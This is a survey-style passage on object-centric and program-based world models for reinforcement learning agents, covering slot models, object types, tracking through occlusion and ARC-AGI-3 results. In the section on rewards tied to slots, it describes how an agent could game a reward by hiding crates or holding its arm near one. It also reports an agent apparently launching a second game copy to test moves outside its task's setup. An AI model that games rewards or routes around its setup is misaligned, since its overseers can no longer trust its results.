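Slot models often start with a pretrained vision network, whereas DreamerV3 trains its vision network from scratch, so part of the slot models' advantage could come from better vision. Ugadiarov and colleagues checked this with their agent, ROCA, which uses a pretrained slot network and the graph network described above.

DreamerV3 learned no faster when given an image encoder from a copy of itself that had already solved the task. When given ROCA's slots, joined into one vector, it did worse than ordinary DreamerV3 on every task. Good object information is apparently not enough if the rest of the agent doesn't process objects separately. In the hardest task, which required moving seven shapes to a target on a 10 by 10 grid, ROCA delivered five, and none of the other agents achieved a positive return. On smaller grids, ROCA and DreamerV3 had much closer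 results.

It is less clear how much the object-based prediction contributes. Removing the world model from ROCA hurt its performance. But when Nishimoto and Matsubara added STICA's components one at a time, an object-based world model alone performed only marginally better than an unstructured one. Most of the improvement came from the relevance scores and from a policy and critic that process the slots individually. They ran this test on only two button tasks, where picking out the right object is most of the problem.

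Pretrained vision seems to matter more than object slots for the quality of predicted images. Feng and colleagues compared FIOC-WM with DreamerV3 and with DINO-WM, which has no slots and predicts DINO's features for each image patch. The table shows the perceptual difference between predicted and real images, so lower values are better.

| Environment | DreamerV3 | DINO-WM | FIOC-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
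| Fetch (robot arm with cubes and switches) | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Franka Kitchen | 0.102 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Libero | 0.089 | 0.035 | 0.027 |

DINO-WM already achieves most of the improvement over DreamerV3. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for planning, in a task where a T-shaped block had to be pushed into position. When the objects' appearance changed, a slot model's performance held up best, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and that of an unstructured model whose vision encoder was trained from scratch collapsed. All three models failed when an object's shape changed, since shape affects how objects move on contact.

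### When objects are hard to separate

A slot network can only separate objects in situations similar to those it was trained on. SOLD first trains its slot network on random behaviour, in which a robot almost never lifts a block. When Mosbach and colleagues froze the network after this initial training, lifted blocks dissolved in the reconstructed images. They solved the problem by continuing to train the network while the agent learned.

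ROCA had a similar problem with colour. Its frozen slot network still worked when some shapes changed, but when some colours changed, the agent failed to learn the task within 400,000 steps. Training the slot network further again solved the problem. Both remedies change what the slots contain while the agent is learning, so anything that refers to a slot's contents may have to change too.

Pretrained vision networks also have limitations. Zhang and colleagues report that Cutie can confuse identical objects, a drawback for a method that relies on many instances of one type. Object vectors also represent walls and open space poorly, so OC-STORM still needs the whole image. Vakhitov and colleagues consider the difficulty of separating objects in realistic scenes a major barrier to using ObjectZero outside simulations.

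Nazirjonov and colleagues measured how much poor separation affects planning. They saved a slot network at several stages of its training and built a world model on each version. Success at pushing the block rose with slot quality (correlations of 0.96 on one measure and 0.94 on another), then levelled off once the slots were good. Later versions had also trained for longer, so the correlation may not be due to object separation alone.

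Planning with a different slot network, which split objects between slots and mixed them with the background, succeeded 74.7% of the time, compared with 84.7% for well-separated slots. Success with the poorly separated slots rose to 85.3% when the model also received the robot's own position readings and was trained to predict hidden slots from the others. An agent can therefore perform well even when its slots do not correspond to objects, so a high success rate alone is not evidence that they do.

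## Sorting objects into types and tracking them over time

Even if every slot holds exactly one object, the model must still sort objects into types, because objects of the same type share rules. It must also match objects between frames, because otherwise it can't infer how they moved. An error in either step can change which object a rule or reward applies to, even when the predicted image looks right.

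### Labels, appearance and behaviour

Suppose a room holds three blocks: a loose red one, a red one glued to the floor, and a loose blue one. One person owns the glued red block and the loose blue block, and another owns the loose red block. Sorting by color pairs the two red blocks, sorting by whether a block can move pairs the two loose blocks, and sorting by owner pairs the glued red block with the loose blue one.

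| Criterion | Same type | On its own |
|---|---|---|
| Label given by people (here, the owner) | glued red, loose blue | loose red |
| Similar appearance | loose red, glued red | loose blue |
| Similar behaviour when pushed | loose red, loose blue | glued red |

Labels can capture distinctions that an agent couldn't detect by looking at objects or pushing them, but people have to supply the labels, as they did for DOORMAX. An agent can sort objects by appearance from a single frame, but this helps with prediction only if objects that look alike also act alike. A predictive model needs types based on behaviour, but the agent has to see an object act before it can classify it.

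### Types defined by shared policies

In *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto define two objects as having the same type if the agent can use the same policy for both.

The definition starts from a feature that matters for the task, such as the position of the block the agent is dealing with. Wolfe and Barto then shrink the environment's model by merging states and actions whose differences have no bearing on that feature. A function f maps each state to an abstract state, and a function g_s maps each action available in state s to an abstract action. The smaller model must give the same value for the feature, and its transitions must satisfy

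T′(f(s), g_s(a), f(s′)) = Σ T(s, a, s″), summed over every s″ with f(s″) = f(s′)

A mapping from states to abstract states is called a homomorphism if the probability of reaching an abstract state equals the total probability of reaching the states it stands for. If two objects lead to the same small model, they have the same type. The agent can solve that model once and translate the solution into an optimal policy for either object, whatever reward the agent attaches to the feature.

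Wolfe and Barto tested this on worlds with three blocks. When blue blocks were more slippery than the rest, their algorithm correctly found two behavioural types. A single goal, such as moving a block to a given place, can cover several types, but the agent stores a separate policy for each type because the best method and the chance of success differ.

Types in this sense depend on the task. Objects that share a type when only their position matters may not share one when their colour matters. The models needed for one type can also include all those needed for another. In one test, blue and green blocks stuck to blocks of their own colour, which made them harder to lift, while red and yellow blocks never stuck. Blue and green blocks needed four small models, two of which were enough for red and yellow blocks. An agent that can handle blue blocks can therefore handle red ones, but an agent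 that has only handled red blocks has no policy for blocks that stick.

The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment, and people must specify which parts of a state belong to which object. Wolfe and Barto also point out that a hidden feature may determine an object's type. If the agent couldn't see which blocks were blue, it would have to find the slippery ones by handling them.

### Object files and schemata

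An object can change its behaviour and remain the same object. In Pac-Man, for example, the ghosts move differently when scared. *Object Files and Schemata* (Goyal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) therefore separates an object's state from the rules that update it. An object file holds the state of one ghost, such as its location and velocity. A schema holds one way of moving, which any ghost can use. A ghost that becomes scared switches to another schema but keeps its object file. The paper compares object files to the variables of an object in a computer program, and schemata to the methods that all objects of a class share. Unlike the logical rules in schema networks, these schemata are sets of neural network weights.

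In their model, SCOFF, each time step has three stages:

1. The object files compete for parts of the image, much as slots do.
2. Each object file tries every schema on its current state and keeps the update that fits best.
3. The object files exchange information, so that one object can affect another.

An object file has no weights of its own, so the prediction for an object doesn't depend on which file holds it.

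Goyal and colleagues tested SCOFF on videos of a ball that accelerated, moved at a constant velocity or wandered at random. About five frames into a video, the model settled on one schema for each kind of motion. In videos of six to eight bouncing balls, SCOFF had ten schemata available but used only four by the end of training, so designers don't need to know in advance exactly how many schemata it needs.

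A schema can also stand for a situation instead of a type of object. In a reinforcement learning test, an agent with one object file and four schemata had to find an object, such as a key, in a maze. One schema became active whenever the key was in view, so a goal that referred to whatever activates that schema would be about having a key in view rather than about keys. In rooms larger than those used in training, the agent succeeded in 82% of trials, while an ordinary recurrent network with the same number of parameters succeeded in 74%.

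### How AXIOM assigns types

AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that uses pixels to infer an explicit type for every object. It consists of four mixture models and has no neural networks. A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters, each with its own average and spread. AXIOM adds a cluster when no existing one explains a new observation well enough.

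- The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects. It describes each pixel by its colour and position, and each object by a position, a colour, a width and a height.
- The identity mixture model assigns each object to one of up to 32 types.
- The transition mixture model is a library of simple motions, such as falling, sliding and bouncing. Each is a linear rule that computes an object's next state from its current one, and all objects share the library.
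- The recurrent mixture model selects a motion for each object and predicts the reward. It uses the object's type, position and velocity, the type and relative position of the nearest object, and the agent's action. One of its clusters might represent a ball that reaches the bottom of the screen and costs the player a point.

The identity model uses five numbers, x = (red, green, blue, width, height), and computes

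P(type j | x) ∝ π_j × N(x; μ_j, Σ_j)

Here π_j reflects how common type j has been so far. N is the height of a bell curve with average μ_j and spread Σ_j, so it is large when the object looks like a typical member of type j. AXIOM uses the type to predict how an object will move, but the formula doesn't include movement, so a wrong prediction doesn't change the type.

Every 500 frames, AXIOM merges clusters in the recurrent model if this does not worsen its predictions of motion and reward. Clusters learned from several accidents at different places can then become one general rule. To plan, the agent simulates up to 512 action sequences of 32 steps and scores each by its expected reward and how much the agent would learn from it.

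### AXIOM's results with 10,000 steps

Heins and colleagues designed ten simple arcade-style games in which every object is a single-coloured shape. They compared AXIOM with DreamerV3 and with BBF, a model-free agent designed to learn from little experience. The table shows total reward over 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
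| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM was far ahead in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt. Its lead over DreamerV3 in Bounce and Impact was smaller than the variation between runs. The paper states that AXIOM matched or beat both rivals in every game, but AXIOM came last in Cross and Drive according to the paper's own figures. In Cross, where the player has to cross a road, AXIOM kept colliding with cars because collisions were informative. Without the bonus for learning, it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and scored −7.

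In Hunt, BBF needed 100,000 steps to reach about the score AXIOM had after 10,000. These games suit AXIOM's assumptions well, since colour and shape usually reveal how an object behaves.

### When the colours change

Heins and colleagues also changed the games halfway through the 10,000 steps. When they replaced squares with circles and triangles, AXIOM matched the new shapes to its existing types and kept playing well. When they changed the colours, its performance often fell, then recovered as it created new types and learned how they behaved.

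In Explode, the player moves a bucket to catch bombs that a bomber drops. After the colour change, AXIOM created new types for the player and the bomb. It assigned the bomber, which was now yellow, to the type that had represented the player. A reward defined on that type would then have applied to the bomber.

When the researchers made AXIOM ignore colour from the moment of the change, it identified the objects in Explode by their shapes, and its performance did not fall. Ignoring colour made no difference in Hunt and Fruits, where some helpful and harmful objects have the same shape. Heins and colleagues suggest also using position or movement to identify an object's type, but leave this to future work.

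### Two red blocks

An agent can predict the effects of pushes more accurately if it uses that further evidence to tell loose red blocks from glued ones. Suppose a push moves a loose block 90% of the time and never moves a glued one. An agent that puts both blocks in one type and has pushed each equally often will estimate a 45% chance that a push moves either block. That estimate is wrong for both, and more pushes in the same proportion won't correct it.

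Another agent treats whether a block is loose or glued as a latent variable. When it meets a new red block, it considers both equally likely. If its first push fails, the probability that the block is glued becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.91.

| Pushes so far | Probability that the block is glued | Predicted success of next push, latent type | Predicted success of next push, one red type |
|---|---|---|---|
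| None | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| One failure | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Two failures | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| One success | 0 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

AXIOM might give the glued block an even higher chance of moving than the last column shows. It largely excludes stationary objects from learning, so a block that never moves would do little to weaken a rule learned from a block that moves.

The second agent's advantage depends on remembering which block it pushed. If it looks away and then confuses the two blocks, it will apply what it learned to the wrong one.

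### Why slots have no fixed order

Because slots start at random values, any slot can end up representing any object. Suppose two crates stand still in columns 4 and 8. If they exchange slots between frames, the position stored in each slot changes by four columns, although neither crate moved. A world model trained on such data would have a large error when it correctly predicted that both crates stay put.

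One solution is to compare slots after each frame and choose the pairing with the smallest total difference. In the example, pairing slots by number gives a total difference of 4 + 4 = 8, and pairing them crosswise gives 0. In COMET, Vakhitov and colleagues instead carry the slots over from one frame to the next, as many video models do.

SlotContrast, a method for learning slots from video, makes consistency part of training. It trains each slot to resemble itself in the previous frame more than it resembles any other slot (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026, *iSEE*). Nazirjonov and colleagues used SlotContrast for their planning experiments and no longer needed to match slots. They measured slot quality over whole videos because they consider consistent identity more important for a world model than accurate outlines in individual frames.

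### Objects that disappear from view

These methods work less well when an object is hidden, because slot attention rescales each slot's shares of the patches to add up to 1 before averaging. Suppose a crate's slot normally receives 0.9 of each of ten patches. When a screen hides the crate, the slot might receive only 0.01 of each of ten screen patches. After rescaling, every patch has a weight of 0.1 in both cases. The screen therefore updates the slot as strongly as the crate did and overwrites the slot's description of the crate. When the crate reappears, a different slot may represent it.

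Paudel and colleagues' system, iSEE, compares the attention a slot receives before this rescaling with the slot's earlier maximum. If attention falls far enough below that maximum, iSEE freezes the part of the slot that describes appearance. A separate part continues to track position by following whatever covers the object, such as a cone that carries it away. The system learns to do this from where hidden objects reappear, without labels.

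iSEE was tested on computer-drawn videos in which cones cover a target object and sometimes move it. With a fixed camera, the target returned to its own slot after 86% of occlusions with iSEE, compared with 32% with SlotContrast. The test covered 183 reappearances.

Other models include parts of this solution. AXIOM tracks how long each slot has gone without pixels, which helps it predict when an object that has left the screen will return. Goyal and colleagues tested whether SCOFF could recognize impossible events behind a wall, such as a ball vanishing or changing shape. SCOFF did better than the benchmark's own baseline, with a relative error of 0.34 to 0.42 compared with 0.51 to 0.52, but it was still far from reliable.

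Some models replace slots with particles, which have an explicit position and size. Paudel and colleagues note that the developers of one such model, DDLP, reported cases of two objects sharing one particle and of large objects being split across several. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) presents a newer version that infers a separate latent action for each particle, to account for events such as a new object appearing. This version ties each particle to the part of the image where it started, so a particle need not follow one object across the scene.

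### DLPWM and the moments before contact

In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*, Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues (2025) turned DDLP into a world model for a robot arm. Their model, DLPWM, describes each object by its position, depth, scale, transparency and visual features. They expected a policy with access to these separate attributes to cope better with new combinations of them.

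To test this idea, they built the Generalization Arena, a simulated environment in which the arm has to lift a cube, a ring or an L-shaped piece that is red, blue or green. Seven of the nine combinations appear in training, and the other two are for testing. They trained DLPWM and DreamerV3 on recorded data, with two random seeds. The table shows the perceptual difference between each model's images and the real ones, averaged over ten test episodes. Lower values are better.

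| | DreamerV3, reconstruction | DLPWM, reconstruction | DreamerV3, 15-step prediction | DLPWM, 15-step prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cube lifting | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Arena, familiar combinations | 0.102 | 0.066 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| Arena, new combinations | 0.096 | 0.064 | 0.118 | 0.118 |

DLPWM reconstructed images more accurately than the other model and predicted them about as well. Neither model did noticeably worse on the new combinations, so this test provides no evidence that handling them requires representing objects separately.

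The agents then learned to act in the ordinary cube-lifting task. DLPWM's policy learned to reach the cube within about 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it, and it earned less reward than DreamerV3's. This happened whether a graph network or a transformer combined the objects' descriptions for the policy. Each version ran with only two seeds, and the task did not test whether the policy could handle new shapes and colours.

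To find out why, Ferraro and colleagues examined 39 contacts between the arm and an object in ten episodes. An object's position, scale and visual features should change when the arm touches it, but DLPWM's values for all three began to shift about ten frames earlier on average, when the arm was only close. They suggest that these shifts, together with occasional changes in which slot represents which object, make the policy's input unreliable just when it needs to be precise.

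The paper's abstract calls the shift a key driver of unstable learning, but the evidence only shows that it occurs around the phase where the policy fails. Nobody removed the shift to see whether control improved. There were about four contacts per episode, so some may have closely followed others, and the object could really have been moving before those contacts. Nazirjonov and colleagues' slot model planned well in a task that consists largely of pushing a block, so at least one object-based model can handle physical contact.

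Ferraro and colleagues propose, but have not tested, giving the policy both the current value and a running average of each slot. If the newest frame counts for 10% of the average, an error of 1 moves the average by 0.1 if it lasts one frame and by 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 if it lasts ten. A slower average would be less affected by longer errors but would also lag further behind real movement.

### A reward tied to one slot

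Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the position in slot 3 lies inside a loading bay. Slot 3 holds a red crate outside the bay, and slot 5 holds a blue crate inside it. If a robot hides both crates and they exchange slots, the reward rises from 0 to 1 although neither crate has moved. The agent then cannot increase its reward by fetching the red crate. If hiding crates tends to cause such swaps, the agent could even learn to hide them.

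Repeated occlusions make the target more likely to lose its slot. If each occlusion carried the same independent risk, the target's chance of returning to its own slot after every one of five occlusions would be 47% at iSEE's 86% success rate and about 0.3% at SlotContrast's 32%.

A reward that counted the crates in the bay across all slots would be 1 both before and after the swap. It would avoid this error only if the model still recognized both objects as crates, and AXIOM's recoloured bomber shows that a model can also assign a type to the wrong object.

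Drift in a slot's position value can cause a false reward without any swap. If the bay begins at column 8 and the crate is at 7.8, a shift of 0.3 toward the bay makes the crate appear to be inside it. If the value shifts whenever the arm comes near, as in DLPWM, the agent could earn the reward by holding its arm beside the crate.

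## World models written as programs

The contents of a slot can drift unnoticed because a slot is a list of numbers. Some agents instead keep their world model as source code, which people can read. The agent runs the code to predict what an action would do, and rewrites it when a prediction is wrong. Theory-based agents such as EMPA also had readable rules, but only in a small language designed for arcade games. A general language such as Python can express almost any rule, including that pulling a lever makes a distant door vanish. This flexibility makes the right program much harder to find, so most of these agents have a large language model write it.

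The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts having a language model write the world model as a program with using the language model itself as the world model. A language model that predicts each next state directly can give different predictions for the same input, while a program it wrote gives the same prediction every time, and people can rerun and test it.

### WorldCoder's loop

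WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) introduced in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, is an early example. It represents a state as a set of objects. Each has a name, a position and further attributes that depend on its type, such as whether a door is locked. Tang and colleagues compare this to an object-oriented MDP. The world model consists of two Python functions, one that predicts the next state and one that predicts the reward. The agent builds and uses them in a loop:

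1. Record. The agent starts with at least ten random actions and stores every transition.
2. Propose. A language model, GPT-4, reads a sample of the transitions and writes the two functions.
3. Test. The agent runs the functions on all the stored transitions and compares the predictions with what happened.
4. Repair. GPT-4 receives the program together with transitions that it got wrong, and revises it.
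5. Plan. The agent runs the program to search for actions that lead to reward, and takes the first one. Every new transition goes into the record, and a wrong prediction starts another repair.

Suppose the first program moves a crate east whenever a robot pushes it east. This fits the record until a crate in column 9 does not move because there is a wall against it. GPT-4 might then add the exception "unless there is a wall to the east" or "unless the crate is in column 9", and either would fit the record.

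The second condition, which Tang and colleagues call optimism, is that the program must predict that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. An agent that has never received a reward must therefore invent a rule for getting one. If the instruction is "open the door with the key", the reward function might reward touching the key. This is wrong, but it leads the agent to the key, where it can learn something useful. At that stage, reading the reward function would reveal a guess rather than the task's real goal.

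Tang and colleagues prove that the agent needs at most D × (K + 1) actions to reach the goal if its planner is perfect and one of the candidate programs is correct. D is the number of actions in the longest of the shortest routes between any two states. K, a measure of how varied the candidate programs are, is the size of the largest set of observations in which, for each observation, some program explains all the others but not that one. Each failed plan adds an observation to such a set, so at most K plans can fail before one succeeds, and each plan takes at most D actions.

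In Sokoban, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions and could then solve levels with more boxes. Deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4's training text included Sokoban, but a language model that chose each move directly solved only 15% of basic levels. WorldCoder also learned a version with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. WorldCoder failed on levels with five or more boxes because its planner could not search far enough. It also requires a deterministic environment and a list of objects as input.

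### Many small programs

A single program becomes harder to write as the environment gets more complicated. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested WorldCoder on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a character climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 lines of code, and its model allowed the character to fly.

Their own system, PoE-World (Product of programmatic Experts), has a language model write hundreds of small programs. Each covers one regularity, such as "a player who touches a skull dies". The system multiplies their predictions:

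p(o | h) ∝ p₁(o | h)^θ₁ × p₂(o | h)^θ₂ × … × pₙ(o | h)^θₙ

Here o is the next observation, h is the history of observations and actions, pᵢ is the probability that program i gives to o, and θᵢ is that program's weight. The symbol ∝ means that the system rescales the products to add up to 1. It does this separately for each attribute of each object.

The programs are ordinary Python and contain no probabilities. If a program sets an attribute to a value, PoE-World gives that value most of the probability and spreads the rest over the other values. If the program's condition does not hold, PoE-World gives all values the same probability, so the program does not affect the result.

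Suppose program 1 predicts that a crate moves east when a robot pushes it east, and program 2 predicts that a crate stays still when there is a wall to its east. Each program gives its prediction a probability of 0.8. If the robot pushes a crate east when there is a wall to the crate's east, both programs apply.

| Crate's next move | Program 1 | Program 2 | Combined, weights 1 and 1 | Combined, weights 1 and 2 |
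|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| West | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In the last column, the products are 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 for east, 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for no movement and 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001 for west. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.073, gives the probabilities. Away from walls, program 2 gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3, so the combined prediction is the same as program 1's.

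PoE-World chooses the program weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, then deletes programs whose weight is below 0.01, so it can discard one bad rule while keeping the others. Each program applies to every object of one type, so it is a template, like a schema. A few hard constraints exclude impossible scenes, for example by requiring a player's feet to line up with the top of a platform.

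### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

PoE-World started with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game, and the Montezuma's Revenge demonstration earned no reward. The agent then played for at most 3,000 steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also built a variant of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a variant of Montezuma's Revenge with a new map and more enemies. PPO, the model-free method in the comparison, trains a neural network policy.

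| | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World still lost at Pong, where the score is the player's points minus the opponents' and a game ends at 21. PPO overtook it after more than a million steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the agent collected the first key, which no other method did. PoE-World's two scores of 100 don't reflect its many failed attempts, because the researchers ran the planner three times on each world model and counted the repeats as part of training. Five of nine attempts succeeded in the original game, and four of nine in the variant. Without the hard constraints, only two of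 nine succeeded in each.

The model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code. On frames from random play, it predicted 76% of the attributes of moving objects correctly, but the complete next observation only 31% of the time. Each program is easy to read, but the whole model's predictions are harder to work out because they depend on which programs apply and how much weight each has.

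PoE-World works from a list of objects rather than pixels. The list comes from OCAtari, a tool that reads object positions from the game's memory. OCAtari missed objects and misplaced some outlines, so Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected its output by hand for both games. They write that this made it infeasible to test the full set of Atari games.

### Building the model from video

Two later systems start from images. *Finite Automata Extraction* (Goel, Guzdial and Sarkar, 2025) uses a neural network to find recurring images, called sprites, in gameplay video. It then searches for a short list of if-then rules for each type of sprite, without using a language model. In a simplified Pac-Man with one ghost, the system learned that the ghost follows Pac-Man and turns blue when Pac-Man eats a power pellet. It got the rules right for two of the four sprite types. In River Raid, it could not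 learn how fuel tanks move, because a tank covered two grid cells in some frames and three in others.

One of the two correct programs changes a power pellet into Pac-Man when Pac-Man is next to it. This looks right on screen because Pac-Man moves into the pellet's cell, but it describes the objects incorrectly, since the pellet should disappear and no second Pac-Man should appear. A goal that mentioned either object type could go wrong even though the predicted pictures were accurate.

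PlaySmith, from Tong, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Playing*, has a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, build three components:

- an observer that detects objects and tracks each one from frame to frame
- a predictor, written as code, that simulates how the objects will move
- a controller, also code, that tries out sequences of actions in the predictor and takes the first action of the best one.

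To write the predictor, the model has to identify which movements the player causes, so PlaySmith lists each action next to the distance every object moved. For example, the lists might show that a basket moves left or right depending on the key pressed, while fruit falls at the same speed whatever the player does, so only the basket responds to the player. Without these lists, the predictor's one-step-ahead accuracy fell from 0.835 to 0.536, where 1 is perfect.

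Tong and colleagues tested PlaySmith on eight browser games. They scaled scores so that random play gets 0 and a reference controller that can read the game's internal state gets 1. With the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, PlaySmith averaged 0.299. The same model choosing each action directly from screenshots averaged 0.103 and took 4.5 seconds per step, while PlaySmith's finished code took 0.3 seconds. GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the eight models, averaging 0.706, although it built the least accurate observer.

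Coding agents, which are language models that can write, edit and run files, can also create worlds instead of learning existing ones. In Chen, Lin and Zhang's *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state and rules of an invented world in code, and a video model turns the state into realistic images. For example, the code determines whether an attack hits, while the video model determines how the attack looks.

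### Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 hand-made, turn-based games that test whether an agent can learn an unfamiliar environment. The agent sees a grid of coloured cells but is not told the rules, the goal or what its actions do. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public.

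The scores rose from almost zero to 100% within a year:

| Model | Date (2026) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, visible notes only | September | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, hidden reasoning kept | September | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100.00% |

The July and November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists them without specifying how the models' memory was handled.

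The early models often noticed what an action did but drew the wrong general rule. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs and found this to be the most common failure. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered within six steps that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container before pouring to reproduce a target pattern.

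An agent could also solve a level with a false rule. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while using the false rule that a click teleported its character. As in Ejaz and Bareinboim's traffic example, that level was consistent with both the true rule and a false one. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus extended its mistake into a broader rule, that it should click every target to fill it, and never recovered. GPT-5.5 more often produced the right hypothesis without sticking with it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

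### Astra's notes and solvers

GPT-6 Astra's two scores come from different ways of handling its memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the system compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives examples of the notes, which record objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand Astra made up for each game.

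The note "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" gives the player's position and direction and records that the player is carrying nothing. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan for a game with adjustable mechanisms. Astra used the colour numbers 8 and 10 as names for the mechanisms. In the terms of typed models, the first note describes an instance by its attribute values, and the second is a sequence of changes to attributes.

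ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup where it could run code. Astra built parsers for the board, models of the game state and search programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared the predicted outcomes with the actual ones, much like the testing step in WorldCoder.

Schema networks have entities built in, and slot models have a fixed set of vectors for objects. Astra produced object-level descriptions although the setup did not restrict what it wrote. A general model can therefore describe a new environment in terms of objects without an architecture that imposes them.

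Language models learn from text and code full of named objects, and the games contain discrete shapes that follow fixed rules, so the objects do not emerge from nothing. The ability is also recent and far from universal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.81% in October. The notes are evidence of what Astra can write down, but they provide little evidence of how its network represents the game.

### Types inferred during play

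OPINE-World (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) requires a language model to keep three linked descriptions of each game. Written notes record types, relations and unproven ideas, a Python program makes predictions, and a table counts the outcomes of each action the agent took, by object type and context.

The table helps the agent notice that a type or context is too broad. Suppose the agent has pushed crates east ten times, and six moved. The games are deterministic, so a mixed result means that the description lacks some distinction. OPINE-World looks for one that separates the outcomes, such as whether there is a wall to the east. It then gives each group a priority for further testing:

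1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of observations)

The mixed group would score 1 − 6/11 = 0.45. After the split, the group of six crates that moved scores 1 − 6/7 = 0.14, and the group of four that didn't move scores 1 − 4/5 = 0.20. A group with a single observation scores 0.5, so the agent has more reason to test it.

OPINE-World raised GPT-5.5's score on ARC-AGI-3's 25 public games from 0.5% to 84.3%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 1.5% to 78.4%. These games are easier than the ones ARC Prize uses for official scores. Without the table, Opus 4.8 scored 58.2%, and the agent repeated itself more and often failed to discover a mechanism it needed.

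Courtis and colleagues also compared ways of organizing the Python program, using the same recorded actions from one game. Code with a strictly separate set of rules for each type predicted unseen transitions worst. Many effects involved several objects and were difficult to assign to any one type. Types that the model had defined wrongly early on also took a lot of work to repair. The most accurate programs represented the state as typed objects but computed interactions in shared code. The comparison covers only one game, but it suggests that a model can benefit from typed objects without giving every type its own rules.

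### Notes or code?

An agent that writes both notes and code may use either to choose its actions. WorldCoder and PlaySmith use the code by design, because a planner or controller runs it before each move. Tong and colleagues confirmed this for PlaySmith by disabling its predictor. Scores fell in all eight games, for example from 315.5 to 115.0 in Fruit Catcher and from 2,240 to 1,880 in Asteroids.

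In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) instructed a coding agent to keep a Python model of each game, test it against past observations, simplify it and plan with it. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 58.12% on the public games. However, it could also act in the game without consulting its model. In an earlier version of the setup, one agent appears to have started a second copy of the game and tried out moves there, which would make a world model unnecessary.

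*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared four sets of instructions to find out which parts mattered. The first required only written notes. The second also required a program, the third added regular requests to simplify it, and the fourth added templates and tools for checking that the program reproduced every recorded frame. The table shows scores on the public games.

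| Model and reasoning effort | Notes | Notes and program | With simplification | With checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

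A program alone did not reliably help, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The version with checking always scored highest, but in the four GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 settings it used roughly two to three times as many tokens, weighted by price, as notes alone. Each agent played each game only once, so some of the score gaps are too small to trust. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the checking version scored 4.76 on a game where the notes version scored 90.56. That one game lowered the checking version's average by over three points, more than its overall lead.

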